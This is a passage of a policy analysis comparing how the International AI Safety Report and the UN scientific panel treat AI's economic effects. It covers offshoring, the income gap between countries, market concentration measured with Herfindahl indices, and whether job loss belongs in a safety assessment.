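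| | Agent in a rich country | Agent in a poorer country | Saving from offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost without AI | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Cost of the same work with AI | $8.50 | $3.50 | $5 |

With AI, one agent does the work of four, and the software costs $1 for each hour of work previously needed. The poorer country is still cheaper, but the saving falls from $20 to $5, which may no longer justify managing a contract abroad. Even if the company stays, the agents in the poorer country earn a quarter as much in total unless demand grows. If AI handled the whole job without an agent, the poorer country's lower wages would be no advantage. Bengio cites research suggesting that countries with many workers in outsourced IT services face the greatest risk.

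Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's effect on economic growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Such a difference could widen the income gap between countries even if incomes rose in both. For example, if AI added 10% to an average income of $50,000 in a rich country and 4% to one of $2,000 in a poor country, incomes would rise to $55,000 and $2,080, and the rich country's average would go from 25 times the poor country's to about 26 times. The estimate is a projection, and it could be wrong if adoption in poorer countries speeds up.

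Countries with low exposure to AI may lose fewer jobs, but they may also gain less productivity and fall further behind. A country of farmers and street traders, for example, has fewer office jobs for AI to replace or make more productive. A country that exports office services could fare worst, with many jobs at risk and most of the owners and customers who benefit living elsewhere.

### How poorer countries could catch up

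Poorer countries can benefit from a leading model without building one. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download, let a hospital or ministry adapt AI to its own needs. The United Nations panel notes that sensitive data can stay in the country and that the developer cannot revoke access. Users still need computers to run the model, and they usually cannot reproduce it. Anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or stop misuse.

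Lower prices can bring in new users quickly. Misra and colleagues found a sharp increase in AI use worldwide after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a cheap assistant in January 2025. But cheap access mainly narrows the gap between countries in AI use. The cost of training the most advanced models has been rising, so the gap in building them could widen even as the chatbots available worldwide improve.

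For many purposes a country may not need the best model. Bengio cites a study in which workers did translation tasks about 12% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their AI assistant. On that evidence, a translator with a somewhat older model would be only a little slower than a rival with the latest one. It is unclear whether this applies to other tasks, and it probably doesn't apply to work that an older model cannot do at all.

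The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies have most to gain from affordable "small AI" built for particular tasks and local languages. Some evidence from health care supports this. The United Nations panel reports that an assistant in one country's national health app was 93% accurate at initially assessing patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but it saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

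AI could also help skilled people in poorer countries compete for remote work. A programmer in Nairobi who writes imperfect English could use it to polish a proposal for a client in London, and to work faster once hired. Bengio mentions this possibility alongside the risk to outsourcing. But the client has the same software and may use it to do the job without her. Freelance translators have already lost work in this way, while demand for machine learning programmers has grown. The gains therefore probably depend on whether people can move into work that clients cannot yet hand to AI.

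Most of the barriers to catching up are longstanding. The World Bank lists weak electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions. Cheaper models don't fix any of these, and in poorer countries the workers AI could help most are often those without internet access. Poorer countries could still catch up, but better AI alone seems unlikely to make that happen.

### How the assessments' treatment has changed

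The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had a four-page section on the AI R&D divide and discussed income gaps between countries in its labour section. The 2026 edition has no section on the divide. Apart from the adoption figures, its labour section covers inequality within and between countries in one five-sentence paragraph.

In 2025 Bengio wrote that AI was likely to worsen global inequality if mainly high-income countries adopted it. The 2026 edition is more cautious and says only that AI "could" widen inequality. It keeps the points about faster adoption in rich countries and less offshoring, and adds the growth estimate. It leaves out data labelling and the possible gains for remote workers, which were part of the case against the forecast.

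These cuts follow from the edition's focus on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. The narrower scope is slightly at odds with the edition's foreword, in which Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for the Global South and calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

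The United Nations panel treats inequality between countries as a central theme, discussing it in the economic section and in the findings on who trains leading models, which languages the models serve and which governments can shape them. The panel suggests that groups of countries may have to pool money, data, energy and talent to develop AI, and mentions the UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI. It covers gaps in building and influencing AI more thoroughly than gaps in income, and does not estimate how far countries' incomes might diverge.

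### Evidence that may not travel

The United Nations panel warns that the economic evidence comes mostly from rich countries, large firms, formal jobs and uses of AI in English. Policy based on this evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The warning applies to nearly all the evidence on jobs. The main employment records are American, Danish and British, and most productivity experiments tested office workers or programmers. One of the few trials in a poorer country, with small businesses in Kenya, found no average benefit from AI advice.

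Data on informal work are especially poor. Suppose a man earns cash by typing letters and filling in forms at a market stall, and his customers start using a free chatbot instead. He has no employer, no payroll record and probably no unemployment insurance. He could lose most of his income without affecting any of the measures that researchers use in the United States or Denmark. Joint ILO and World Bank research on Latin America found exposure to AI mainly among educated city dwellers with formal jobs, so his case may be unusual, but current data could not show whether it was.

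The bias could hide effects in either direction. Slow adoption may mean that AI displaces fewer people in poorer countries than in rich ones. But those who lose work may suffer more, because they have smaller savings and less state support. The benefits could also be larger than rich-country studies suggest in places where AI provides help that people otherwise wouldn't get, such as medical advice in a district without a doctor.

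AI's effects on employment are hard to compare even between rich countries. The United Nations panel contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs with near-zero effects in Denmark, and treats the difference as evidence that institutions matter. But the American study compares jobs by exposure, while the Danish one compares people and workplaces by chatbot use, so the results could differ even if AI had the same effect in both countries. Institutions may well matter, but to show that, researchers would need to make the same comparison in both countries, and then in countries where most people work informally.

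## Measures of market concentration

A few companies and countries supply most of the world's leading AI. The 2025 edition of Bengio's Safety Report has a section on this market concentration and the related danger that one faulty model could fail in many places at once.

### The argument in the 2025 edition

Bengio starts with the cost of training. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million in 2023, compared with $930 in 2017 for the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also need scarce researchers and large datasets, many of which belong to established firms. A start-up has to pay for all this before it has a product to sell.

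Once a company has trained a model, each extra query costs little, so its average cost falls as it adds customers. Suppose two companies each spend $500 million on training. If one has 100 million customers and the other has 5 million, training costs $5 per customer at the first and $100 at the second. The larger company also collects more data from users, which it can use to train its next model. Start-ups that do well tend to become takeover targets, so public funding for them may not produce lasting rivals.

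Bengio concludes that a few companies will probably dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is built and released. Hospitals, banks and security firms also increasingly rely on the same few models, which makes each model a single point of failure, where one flaw could disrupt all of these organisations at once.

User data seems the weakest part of this argument. Bengio does not estimate how much this data improves later models, and developers now train partly on synthetic data and automated feedback. High training costs and economies of scale would favour large companies even if user data gave them no advantage.

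### Economic power and fragility

The 2025 section discusses two harms together, economic power and fragility. Economic power lets a company charge high prices, earn high profits and influence customers or governments. Fragility means that many organisations can fail at once because they depend on the same system.

Suppose three banks each use a model that fails on 1% of days. If the models are separate and fail independently, all three fail on the same day about once in a million days. If the banks share one model, all three are affected together once in 100 days. Each bank is affected on the same number of days either way, so none has much reason to change supplier, but a shared failure could stop payments across a country.

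High prices and a common failure across many systems can each occur without the other. A monopolist could charge high prices while running several unrelated models, and a hundred software firms could compete fiercely while all building on one cheap model. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 edition that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Breaking up a dominant developer might therefore lower prices but do little to prevent a common failure.

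The two harms also require different evidence. Prices, profit margins and the ease of switching suppliers are evidence about economic power. To assess fragility, researchers need to know which organisations depend on which models, whether they have backups and how failures spread. Bengio found no established way to model that spread. An insurer may not know which model its software supplier uses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial regulation in Britain, points out that no firm can fully observe how closely its risks match those of the rest of its sector.

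There is little direct evidence of one AI model failing across several sectors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a series of failures at Amazon's online store in March 2026, after the company made its own coding agent mandatory for most engineers. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Even if they were, the example concerns one company's store. A failure across sectors is plausible, but the case for it rests mainly on scenarios and comparisons with other shared systems.

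### Market shares and the Herfindahl index

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few companies. It does not show how evenly they divide that share. The Herfindahl index does, by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. These two invented markets have the same three-company share:

| Market | Three largest companies | Other companies | Three-company share | Herfindahl index |
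|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25 with 1% each | 75% | 1,900 |
| B | 65%, 5%, 5% | 25 with 1% each | 75% | 4,300 |

Market B scores much higher because one company dominates it. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

Small errors in market shares can matter near such a threshold. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 67% of cloud computing, in which companies rent computers over the internet, but refers readers to a chart whose caption puts the share at "over ¾". The index is lowest when the three companies have equal shares, so a combined share of 67% implies a value of at least 1,496, and 75% implies at least 1,875. The lower share is probably right. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD's competition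 committee, report over 60%, citing newer figures from the author Bengio cites.

### How concentration varies by layer

AI depends on a chain of products. Specialised machines make chips, cloud companies put them in data centres, developers use the chips to train and run models, and other firms build applications on the models. The first five rows below use shares from Jackson and Hogg, and the last uses an estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. The final column shows the lowest Herfindahl index consistent with each share.

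| Layer | Largest suppliers | Reported share | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making the latest chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Only supplier | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% | 6,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Over 50% | 2,500 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together | 1,200 |
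| Language models sold to businesses through an interface for software | Three companies | 88% together | 2,580 |

The chip layers are the most concentrated. Cloud computing looks much less concentrated, but its true index is higher than 1,200 if the three companies differ in size.

Jackson and Hogg warn that they did not formally define these markets, and that the definition can change the result substantially. Nvidia's share covers only graphics processors, not the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds. In China, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the market for AI chips in 2025 and Huawei had 28%, which gives an index of at least 3,700. The cloud figures include ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI.

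The United Nations panel puts the combined annual revenue of five specialised AI model developers at $73 billion in 2026, including $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. These two companies account for almost 99% of the total, but this is not their market share because the group excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. Shares of chatbot users are also hard to calculate. OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users and several rivals report hundreds of millions, but the companies do not publish comparable totals, and many people probably use more than one chatbot.

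A single market share for all AI applications would mean little, because software for radiologists doesn't compete with software for lawyers. According to Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets*, AI may make it easier for new firms to enter markets for AI applications, depending on their access to data and computing power. If many new legal software firms built on the same model, their market would become less concentrated but more fragile.

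### How long a lead in models lasts

A market share describes one moment, but competition authorities also care whether new companies can enter and customers can leave. The model layer looks fairly open by that test. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from June, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at some price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and each model usually holds such a position for only a few months.

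The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large companies dominate it. Its count of eight includes developers whose models are good for their price but not the best overall, so it overstates how many companies compete for customers who need the most capable model.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its model would therefore soon face rivals offering a similar one for much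 less.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which the cost of solving problems fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Even the slowest of these declines would be hard to reconcile with a few companies keeping the price of existing capabilities high.

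Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition in the newest capabilities. A bank that needs the best available model to find flaws in its software may not be able to use last year's model instead, even at a tenth of the price. Customers' total bills can also rise, because AI agents use many more tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. If the price per token falls by 80% but an agent uses 20 times as many, the bill quadruples.

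Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices, but Bengio found that their overall effect on concentration is unsettled. It depends on how freely others may use the model, how far it trails its rivals, and whether the market is for models or applications. They also have a mixed effect on fragility. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep working when the developer's service fails, but the developer cannot correct a flaw in every copy already downloaded.

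### Rising costs at the frontier

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance. A company that wants to lead has to train a better model, and training is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since 2020 the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train, a leading model two years later would cost about $12 billion.

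Developers' total spending on computing is also rising quickly, growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending is only partly a barrier to entry, because companies also need computers to serve paying customers. But a new rival would need a great deal of money before it had such customers.

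Many companies may be able to offer the previous year's AI capabilities even though few can afford to develop new ones. Rising development costs have not stopped new companies from entering the market so far, since the OECD's group of leading developers grew while costs were rising. However, these costs may have limited entry to companies with very rich backers.

The markets for chips and cloud computing are harder to enter. Jackson and Hogg note that a single chipmaking tool can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that new factories take years to build. Customers also find it difficult to switch suppliers. Many AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and a data centre that changes chip supplier may have to alter its cooling and power systems. Cloud companies often charge customers for moving data elsewhere.

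Nvidia's gross margin is over 70%, so less than $30 of every $100 in sales covers the direct cost of its products. This margin is better evidence of economic power than Nvidia's market share, though it doesn't show that the company has behaved improperly. Jackson and Hogg argue that concentration is not inherently a problem, because high profits can reward past innovation and fund more of it. They worry more about what a dominant company does next, such as buying small rivals or offering discounts meant to keep customers from using those rivals.

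Companies in one layer also invest in companies in another. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Nvidia announced plans in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Such deals give developers computing power without the cost of building data centres, but a supplier may favour the developers it partly owns when chips are scarce.

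Competition between models can therefore coexist with economic power in the layers below. The translation agency could switch chatbots every month and still pay indirectly for Nvidia's chips. These layers also have some competition. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in graphics processors, has a large supply deal with OpenAI, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have won big orders because demand exceeds supply.

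### Remedies and their side effects

Competition authorities can block mergers, act against exclusionary deals and make it easier for customers to switch. Jackson and Hogg also suggest public investment in computing power and open-source technology. But they found little enforcement so far, and many partnerships involve minority stakes that may fall outside merger rules. The OECD's brief warns that intervening early could hamper innovation, but that authorities who intervene late may find a few companies too entrenched to dislodge.

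Reducing fragility requires other measures. Bengio lists technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, all of which add cost and complexity. *The AI Resilience Gap* discusses Britain's Critical Third Parties regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. Regulators could make such a supplier more reliable without reducing its profits. Banks could also keep a backup model, which would help during an outage but might not help if both models had the same flaw.

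More competition could also make AI less safe. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raises the opposite concern, that companies with monopoly profits could afford to develop more powerful models sooner, before anyone has made them safe. A market with a few rich companies competing closely, which is roughly what the OECD describes, could have both problems.

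### What remains in the 2026 assessments

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) discussed market concentration and single points of failure together. It warned that general-purpose AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before. The 2025 edition also discussed the two together and covered the economics at greater length.

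The 2026 edition dropped the section, but Bengio and colleagues mostly kept the argument about fragility, which now appears among ten challenges for managing AI risks. They also discuss competitive pressure, and they treat training costs mainly as an obstacle to outside scrutiny. The change is easy to miss because Vaishnaw's foreword lists "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews, and a note on the narrower scope gives other topics (bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts) as examples of what it leaves out.

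The United Nations panel puts more weight on economic and political power. It writes that markets for foundation models, the large models on which many applications run, "trend oligopolistic" and generate profits that even firms outside AI must help pay for. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The panel's supply-chain figures use the same 80% and 60% thresholds as Jackson and Hogg's, but the panel does not repeat their warning about how to define the markets.

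The panel also warns that concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Market shares are poor evidence of this risk, because a company with 30% of a market and close ties to a government may have more political influence than one with 80% and no such ties. Records of lobbying, public contracts and government access to companies' systems would be more relevant.

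## Whether economic effects belong in a safety assessment

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report kept its section on jobs but dropped the one on market concentration, while the UN panel covers both. Their mandates differ, and neither mentions job loss.

### What governments asked for

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU traced the "particular safety risks" of the most advanced AI to deliberate misuse and loss of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They mentioned employment once, alongside housing and transport, in a list of areas where AI was already in use. They acknowledged significant risks in those areas too, but looked mainly to existing international forums to address them. They also endorsed inclusive growth and help for developing countries, but as aims of cooperation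 rather than safety matters.

A day later the UK government commissioned the Safety Report, with a "narrowly defined scope" covering the capabilities and risks of frontier models. It wanted the report to complement work by the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The statement lists no specific risks, economic or otherwise. It limits the kind of AI the report should cover but not the kind of harm, so a frontier model that put millions of people out of work would be within scope.

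Some people at the 2023 AI Safety Summit raised economic concerns. In *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of eight roundtables, Marietje Schaake's group listed threats to equality, including economic opportunities. Tino Cuéllar's group wanted countries to share AI's benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities, and Angela McLean's group warned of the concentration of power already seen with the internet. None of the summaries mentions job losses. Schaake later became a senior adviser to the Safety Report, and Cuéllar informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

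The UN panel has a much wider task. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked it to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and excluded only military uses. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The General Assembly's list of topics for that meeting includes AI's economic implications and the divides between countries.

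The word "opportunities" means that the UN panel, when it assesses effects on jobs, has to consider benefits such as cheaper translations as well as harms such as displaced translators. The Safety Report does not try to assess AI's benefits comprehensively, as Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition, so its account of the labour market could easily be one-sided.

The UN General Assembly also barred employees of the UN system from joining the panel. This explains why no ILO official is a member, but not why none of the panel's rapporteurs came from the ILO. The panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could still ask the ILO for help.

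### The narrowing of 2026

The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks: labour markets, the AI R&D divide, market concentration with single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition lists two, labour markets and human autonomy, and its part on systemic risks shrank from 39 pages to 12. The new section on autonomy covers people's ability to think and decide for themselves when they rely on AI.

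Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for focusing on emerging risks: careful analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, the Bletchley Declaration emphasised risks at the frontier, and other bodies, including the UN panel, consider AI's broader effects. The edition's note on dropped topics gives only examples and does not mention the dropped sections on the R&D divide and market concentration.

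Bengio and colleagues also do not explain why they kept the labour section. Uncertainty may be the reason, but it does not by itself justify keeping that section and dropping the other two. Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously and depend partly on capabilities that do not exist yet, but it is also uncertain how far poorer countries will fall behind and whether a few developers will stay dominant.

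Defining emerging risks as those that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities" doesn't explain the selection of topics either. The 2026 edition covers fake sexual images, which people can make with free or cheap tools and no technical skill. It also covers AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, which are a concern because tens of millions of people use them. Neither harm requires the most advanced models. By contrast, the high cost of training such models is a direct cause of concentration among developers. The definition seems to describe general priorities more than a rule applied to each topic.

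Leaving the broader effects to the UN panel works only if the panel studies them in depth. The panel had no members yet when Bengio and colleagues finished writing. The economics section of the panel's July report is less than two pages long. A largely favourable commentary, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), lists labour, income distribution and social security among the issues the panel did not cover much.

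The United Nations panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its examples include the environment, child safety and financial markets but not jobs, though the list is open and a brief on jobs could still follow. The panel's future is uncertain because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the Trump administration objected to the "nontransparent" choice of members. It also quotes a refusal to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

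### The case for including them

One argument for including economic effects is that they can do severe harm. At the death rates in the Pennsylvania example, a million dismissals of long-serving workers would mean 1,000 to 2,000 extra deaths in the first year. Most people would readily call a faulty medical device that caused that many deaths a safety problem.

There is no proof that AI has caused dismissals on that scale, and the clearest American evidence concerns young people whom firms did not hire. Severity alone is also too broad a criterion, because recessions and trade shocks put people out of work too, and nobody expects AI safety experts to study them. The case for including job losses therefore requires a reason why AI experts in particular should examine them.

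The best reason to include economic effects in a safety assessment is that forecasts of job losses and of other AI risks depend on the same forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Bengio added a note to the 2025 edition about OpenAI's o3 model, writing that its test results were relevant to labour markets as well as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues make the same connection in 2026. Agents that can work for longer without supervision would speed up disruption in the labour market and be harder to stop in time when something goes wrong.

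The same test can inform both kinds of forecast. In 2025 the best agents could complete software tasks that take a person about two and a half hours, but only half the time. Their success rate reached 80% only when the tasks were as short as 20–30 minutes. The shorter time is more relevant to an employer who wants to replace a programmer, because the employer needs reliable work. A hacker can often try again after a failure. If each attempt has an even chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. An agent could therefore be dangerous when used by a hacker well before it could do a programmer's job.

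However, AI experts could publish what they expect AI to be able to do and let economists work out, in a separate report, what it means for jobs. The OECD has already shared forecasts in the other direction, supplying the Safety Report with four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. But the most widely used estimates of exposure are based on earlier AI and do not yet draw on such forecasts. Until they do, a safety assessment may be one of the few places where governments find AI forecasts and effects on jobs together.

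A third argument for including economic effects is legitimacy. Poorer countries are unlikely to build frontier models soon, and their governments may see little point in an assessment that covers only the fears of countries that do. Cuéllar's roundtable listed both benefit-sharing and safety research among its priorities for international cooperation. Fudan University praises the UN panel for placing the Global South at the centre of governance "rather than just treating it as a recipient of technology".

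But poorer countries also have good reasons to care about misuse. The United Nations panel finds them disproportionately exposed to security risks because they rely on foreign software and have fewer resources to cope with attacks. A hospital in Nairobi that cannot afford a security team may have more to fear from AI hacking tools than one in London. Legitimacy is also a weaker argument for the section on jobs, which the 2026 edition kept, than for the one on the R&D divide, because the jobs section relies mostly on evidence from rich countries.

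### The case for leaving them out

The most obvious objection to including economic effects is that other organisations know more about them. The IMF has employment data from most of the world, and the ILO and OECD have studied labour markets for decades. AI experts can make mistakes when summarising this work, as the UN panel did when it presented a forecast of total productivity growth as a forecast of AI's contribution. Bengio and colleagues come closest to this objection when they justify the narrower scope, although they kept the labour section.

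However, these organisations lack information about the most capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies use internal systems more capable than any they have released. An index based on public models can't take those systems into account. Experts who test new models for dangerous capabilities are better placed to warn that, say, AI will soon be able to do most of an accountant's work, but they are no better than anyone else at predicting how many accountants will lose their jobs. This suggests that a safety body should forecast capabilities and leave estimates of employment and pay to economists.

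Another objection is that judgements about inequality depend on values. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60. With rapid automation, income would rise to 120 but wages would fall to 58. With slower automation, income would reach 108 and wages 65. Economists can try to estimate these figures, but they can't determine which outcome is better. Someone who cares most about total income would choose rapid automation, perhaps with a tax on owners of capital to compensate workers, while someone who doubts that the government would pay that compensation would choose slower automation.

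Other AI risks involve value judgements too. Bengio and colleagues write that restricting AI in critical settings could reduce its benefits, while allowing it could increase the risk of losing control. Governments have to decide how much benefit to give up for safety. But almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, whereas people disagree about whether a lower labour share is bad if wages still rise. The objection is therefore stronger against calling inequality a risk than against including involuntary job loss, which few people would welcome. An assessment can also report who gains and who loses without judging the result. Changing the title from "labour market risks" to "labour market impacts" was a step towards this.

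Safety measures built into a model are also of little use against job loss. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. But a translator who wants help translating a contract and a manager who wants to replace her with the chatbot may send it identical requests, and both uses are legitimate. Testing the model before release would show how well it translates, but not which of them will use it.

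This does not settle the question, because many remedies for other AI risks also lie outside the model. The 2026 edition's section on societal resilience covers measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure. If AI makes hacking easier, for instance, hospitals will need to fix their software whatever safeguards developers add. The practical difference is that labour and finance ministries handle unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes, and they may never read a report on AI safety.

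The last objection is that a broad report distracts readers from the most dangerous risks. This is plausible, but the Safety Report's history offers little support for it. The second full edition is shorter than the first, with its conclusion on page 146 rather than page 214, but the part on malicious use takes up 26 pages in both. The cuts therefore didn't make room for a longer discussion of cyberattacks and weapons. A shorter report may well have more readers, but those interested only in bioweapons could already skip the chapter on jobs.

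### Safety as a property of a whole system

A week after the 2025 edition appeared, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticised its idea of safety in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. The field's central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, their instructions and the organisation around them, so a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe.

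Dobbe gives examples to show that a system's reliability doesn't determine whether it is safe. A facial recognition system may identify people almost perfectly and still cause grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for airlines are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

The 2025 edition's glossary defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its examples are dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions. Job loss does not fit this definition, although the edition includes it as a risk. The six translators at the hypothetical agency lose their jobs because the software's output is good, and more translators would probably lose theirs if it were more reliable. In Dobbe's broader sense of safety, the way the agency introduces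 the software could be part of the problem.

Dobbe expects AI to deepen inequality but does not discuss unemployment in detail. His approach, system safety, is hard to extend to a national economy. It assumes that the parts of a system work together towards a common goal, such as getting passengers to their destination, so engineers can decide which outcomes are unacceptable and design the system to prevent them. Nobody designs a labour market, and workers, employers and customers want different things from it. System safety is therefore more useful for questions about a particular workplace, such as whether monitoring software harms the staff, than for deciding how a country should divide its income.

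Dobbe's criticism of the process is easier to apply. He points out that the 2025 edition neither considers whether its list of risks is complete nor explains how the risks were chosen. Dobbe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but his criticism still holds. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but they don't say whom they consulted about it or why they kept some topics. The choices in both editions might be defensible, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

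### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU had to decide what counts as a systemic risk for a different purpose. The Safety Report's authors can add a topic at the cost of a few pages, whereas under the EU's AI Act, developers have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from their models. According to the paraphrase in *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, Article 3 of the Act sets these conditions:

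- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model to the products and firms that depend on it.

Mass unemployment would clearly affect society as a whole, and job losses could spread through every firm that builds on a model. But the Act also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a smaller model can translate contracts well enough to replace translators, those job losses are not specific to the largest models. Job losses that only the most advanced agents could cause might qualify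 as a systemic risk.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions negative effects on "public and economic security". A lawyer could argue that this covers mass unemployment, but "economic security" could equally mean financial stability or the supply of essential goods. Recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, also help to interpret the law but do not create duties of their own.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps developers comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, and Schaake chaired one of the working groups, so two people central to the Safety Report also helped to shape the European rules. The chapter names four risks that developers must always assess, none of them economic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

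Developers must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, they start from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society's well-being. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. The August version includes economic security and concentration of power among its examples of risks to review, but not job loss.

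The Code thus seems to give developers some reason to consider concentration of power, but little reason to consider job loss unless they interpret "economic security" broadly. A developer could review the risk that its model helps someone seize political control and still not consider its own market dominance, because power is not the same as market share.

There are good reasons not to make developers legally responsible for unemployment, but they don't apply to a scientific report that only informs governments. A developer with that duty would have to estimate, before releasing a model, how many jobs it would eliminate and decide whether that number was acceptable. The number depends on how employers use the model and how much demand grows, which the developer neither controls nor knows. It would also be strange to let a private company decide how much unemployment is acceptable.

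### Testing each effect separately

Economic effects are too varied for a single answer. For each effect, it helps to ask whether frontier capability causes it, whether it could be severe and hard to reverse, and whether a safety body can add knowledge that economists lack.

| Effect | Caused by frontier capability? | Severe and hard to reverse? | Can a safety body add knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
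| Displacement | Partly. Ordinary chatbots can replace some work, but mass automation would need more advanced AI | Yes, especially for experienced workers | Yes, about what AI will soon be able to do |
| Lower wages | Only in scenarios of near-complete automation | A collapse would be severe, but taxes and benefits can offset smaller falls | Little, apart from forecasts of capabilities |
| Gap between countries | Mostly no for using AI, indirectly yes for building it | Probably, because skills and infrastructure take years to build | Yes about access to models and testing, little about incomes |
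| Market concentration | Indirectly, through the cost of training | Possibly for chips and political power, less so for models | Yes about shared failures and rushed releases, little about prices |

Among economic effects, job displacement has the strongest case for inclusion in a safety assessment. Some displacement does not require a frontier model, as freelance writers found soon after ChatGPT's release. But whether it spreads to most office work depends on how quickly AI agents improve, which safety researchers already study. The harm to an experienced worker can also last for decades.

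The case for including wages in a safety assessment is weaker, because labour economists are better equipped than safety bodies to find out how automation changes pay in a particular occupation. But a general collapse in wages could leave most people dependent on the state or on the owners of capital, and a safety body could usefully say how close AI is to the near-complete automation that could cause it.

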